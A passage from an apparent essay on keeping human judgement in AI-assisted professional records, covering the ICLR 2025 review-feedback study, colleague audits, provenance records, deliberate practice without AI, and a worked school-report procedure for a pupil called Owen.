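A person can also write the draft and have the AI criticise it. This avoids anchoring because the person writes down their judgement before the AI contributes anything. In the largest test, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), researchers randomly selected half of the roughly 45,000 peer reviews at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, to receive feedback from a system of five language models.

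Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting a review. It pointed out vague criticisms, questions the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed the system not to suggest new ideas, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

Reviewers later revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But these reviews came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received, so the result doesn't describe the typical reviewer, who changed nothing. Overall, reviewers used 17.7% of the suggestions. The feedback made no significant difference to which papers the conference accepted.

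Each review cost about 50 cents to process, so money is no obstacle. For a school, the main drawback is that the teacher still has to write the report herself, so an AI critic best suits important documents that she would write carefully anyway, such as a referral to a mental health service.

An AI that critiques a person's writing can also end up writing part of it. One reviewer complained that a paper dealt only with image classification. The AI offered two sample questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. It would be safer for the AI to ask the teacher questions and leave the answers to her. If she has written that Owen lacks confidence, it could ask what she has seen him do. One of the chatbots that Chen and Gero tested replied only with questions of this kind.

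### Second readers and provenance records

With all these methods, the school still relies on the person who signs the report to be diligent. A second reader can check whether she was by comparing the report with its sources. Reading the finished report isn't enough, since experienced police supervisors couldn't tell which reports involved AI. The Federation of American Scientists says police in Boulder, Colorado, tried auditing AI-generated reports against video footage each month, and Oklahoma City tried comparing them with reports written by officers. It gives no results for either.

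An audit of a sample finds few of the errors. In the earlier example, 300 of the 9,000 reports teachers sent home contained a serious error. If colleagues audit one report in ten, they will read about 30 of those 300 and may miss the errors in some of them. If a teacher has one faulty report in her class of 30, her colleague has only a one-in-ten chance of drawing it.

A council can tell from 900 audited reports whether its error rate is nearer 3% or 10%, which it can't learn from complaints. The audit also gives each teacher a reason to check every report, as long as nobody tells her in advance which ones her colleague will read. The colleague should look at the notes and marks before the report, to avoid anchoring on it. Two friends could defeat the system by approving each other's reports unread, so someone else should pair the teachers.

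When an audit finds an error, the school needs to know where it came from. A provenance record shows which words the AI wrote, which the teacher wrote, and what she changed. Zindulka and colleagues found that people can't reliably remember this. California now requires police to keep the AI's first draft.

The record may also help the writer while she works. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites a writing tool that increased writers' sense of agency by tracking where each piece of text came from, which made them consider what the AI had contributed. *Who Owns the Text?* recommends showing people this information when they decide whether to keep a sentence. If Owen's teacher saw the AI's words in grey until she accepted or changed them, she would at least know which judgements she had not made herself.

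The record is cheap to store, but managers may be tempted to use it to monitor how fast each teacher works and how much she edits. A school should decide beforehand who may look at it. The record is also easy to falsify, because a teacher can retype a paragraph from a chatbot on her phone and the software will log it as her own.

### Practice, and corrections from the person described

Regular work without AI is meant to prevent deskilling, and it also shows whether an organisation could manage without the tool. A teacher might write two of her 30 reports without AI each year. At 30 minutes each, compared with ten for a skimmed AI draft, this would take her an extra 40 minutes. The school should choose the two pupils at random, or she may pick the ones who are easiest to describe.

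Nobody seems to have tested how much practice people need. The evidence that experienced doctors lose skills is disputed, so the case for practice is strongest for new teachers, who might write all their reports without AI in their first year. Auditors could also compare these reports with AI-assisted ones.

The person being described can catch errors that no colleague would notice. Owen knows why he stopped talking in groups, and his mother knows whether he is quiet at home. Some carers who read about Alex's assessment wanted Alex to have the same chance to correct the summary.

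A useful notice would tell Owen's parents what the AI did, whom to ask about the report, and how to get a mistake corrected. The teacher could also read Owen the sentence about group work before the report goes out and ask him whether it is right.

He might say yes to please her, and some parents will object to a judgement because they dislike it. She should correct factual errors, but where they disagree about a judgement, she can keep her sentence and add theirs. The school can undermine the arrangement by hiding the notice in its privacy policy.

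### Owen's report from start to finish

Several of these methods fit together in one procedure. Owen's teacher opens a form with no draft in it and dictates three things she has observed:

- He reads well above his age and chose to read aloud to a younger class.
- He has said little in group work since a falling-out in March, though he talks freely with adults.
- He still hesitates over his seven and eight times tables.

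She then adds a judgement: "He is confident enough but wary of that group, and would do better with one partner he trusts." She marks the falling-out as background because it involves another child and shouldn't appear in the report.

The AI turns this into a short paragraph and shows her the source of each sentence. It flags its own claim that Owen's quietness "has affected his progress in mathematics" because nothing in her notes supports it, and she deletes the claim. She also changes "reserved" back to "wary", since it's the group that bothers him.

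The software then hides the draft and her notes, picks one sentence that contains a judgement, the one about a trusted partner, and asks her to explain it aloud. She says that the pupil talked all the way through a science project when she paired him with a boy from another table. If she had nothing to say, she would have to find out more or take the sentence out. She could still bluff, but for one report in ten a colleague will listen to the recording. The colleague reads the notes and marks first, then the report, and asks her about anything that doesn't fit. The school deletes the recordings once the audit is over.

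The minutes below are an illustration, and nobody has measured them.

| Step | Minutes per report | Class of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher records three observations and a judgement | 10 | 5 hours |
| The AI words them and flags unsupported claims | 1 | 30 minutes |
| The teacher checks the draft and deals with the flags | 6 | 3 hours |
| She explains one sentence unaided | 2 | 1 hour |
| A colleague audits one report in ten, at 15 minutes each | 1.5 | 45 minutes |
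| Total | 20.5 | 10 hours 15 minutes |
| Writing by hand | 30 | 15 hours |

On these figures the school saves 4 hours and 45 minutes per class, about half of what it would save if she skimmed the drafts. Nearly all the saving depends on the first line, the time she takes to decide what she thinks of each child. If she needs 20 minutes per child, the procedure takes half a minute longer than writing by hand. She may need 20 minutes for Owen and five for a pupil she finds easier to judge.

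The headteacher would have to set aside a little over ten hours, including the colleague's time. If he allows only five, teachers will skip the steps that nobody can check.

Teachers may also abandon the tool. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher named Riva, who says that people in routine work typically abandon systems that require more thought, however much the systems improve their decisions. He expects more patience from professionals in high-stakes fields such as healthcare. School reports probably fall in between, and a teacher who finds the form tiresome can open an ordinary chatbot instead. The school should first try the procedure with a few classes, including some teachers who didn't volunteer, and drop any step that finds nothing.

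The procedure can't make up for a teacher who hasn't noticed much. If she can't think of three observations about a child, she finds that out when she fills in the form in June, which is late but leaves time for a conversation.

### When to leave AI out, and when to leave it alone

Some records are better written without an AI draft, however careful the procedure. The clearest case is a record that serves as evidence of what the person signing it saw and remembers. Stanley argues that after an incident such as a police shooting, officers should give their account before they see any video, because the footage can change what they remember. An AI draft based on the footage could do the same. Officers can still dictate their accounts and have software transcribe them.

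Some organisations have ruled out AI for some kinds of work. In 2024, according to Davis, Oklahoma City's police did not use Draft One for arrests, felonies or violent crimes after local prosecutors advised caution. Forces in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI at every level of investigation. Draft One's default settings excluded felonies and arrests at the time, but Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that police and prosecutors were "rapidly turning off the restrictions". A limit that a busy department can switch off may not last long. The order that barred child protection staff in Victoria from using ChatGPT was stronger because it came from a regulator.

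Councils have good reason to set a similar limit on statutory meetings, such as a child protection conference, where professionals decide whether a child needs a formal protection plan. A wrong word there can affect where a child lives, and the family may be too frightened to challenge it. Sensitive conversations need a separate rule, because being recorded can itself cause harm. Some social workers already refuse to record people with paranoia or schizophrenia. Under a ban, the worker goes back to taking notes when she should be looking at the child, so the council should provide a human note-taker for these meetings.

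A signatory should also write without an AI draft when she needs the writing to work out what she thinks. This applies to a social worker's first assessment of a family and to a teacher's reports on the few pupils in each class who puzzle her. If a signatory has no time to check an AI draft against any other source, a shorter report in her own words is safer.

At the other extreme, software can fill in Owen's name, his attendance figure and the date of parents' evening without anybody reading the result. Each has one right answer in the school's database, which ordinary software can copy without a language model. Errors are usually easy to notice and correct, although a wrong attendance figure is serious if the council might fine his parents over it. A newsletter item about a samosa sale needs little more than a glance before it goes out. But if the software adds that Owen's attendance is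 "disappointing", that is a judgement, and his teacher needs to decide whether she agrees.
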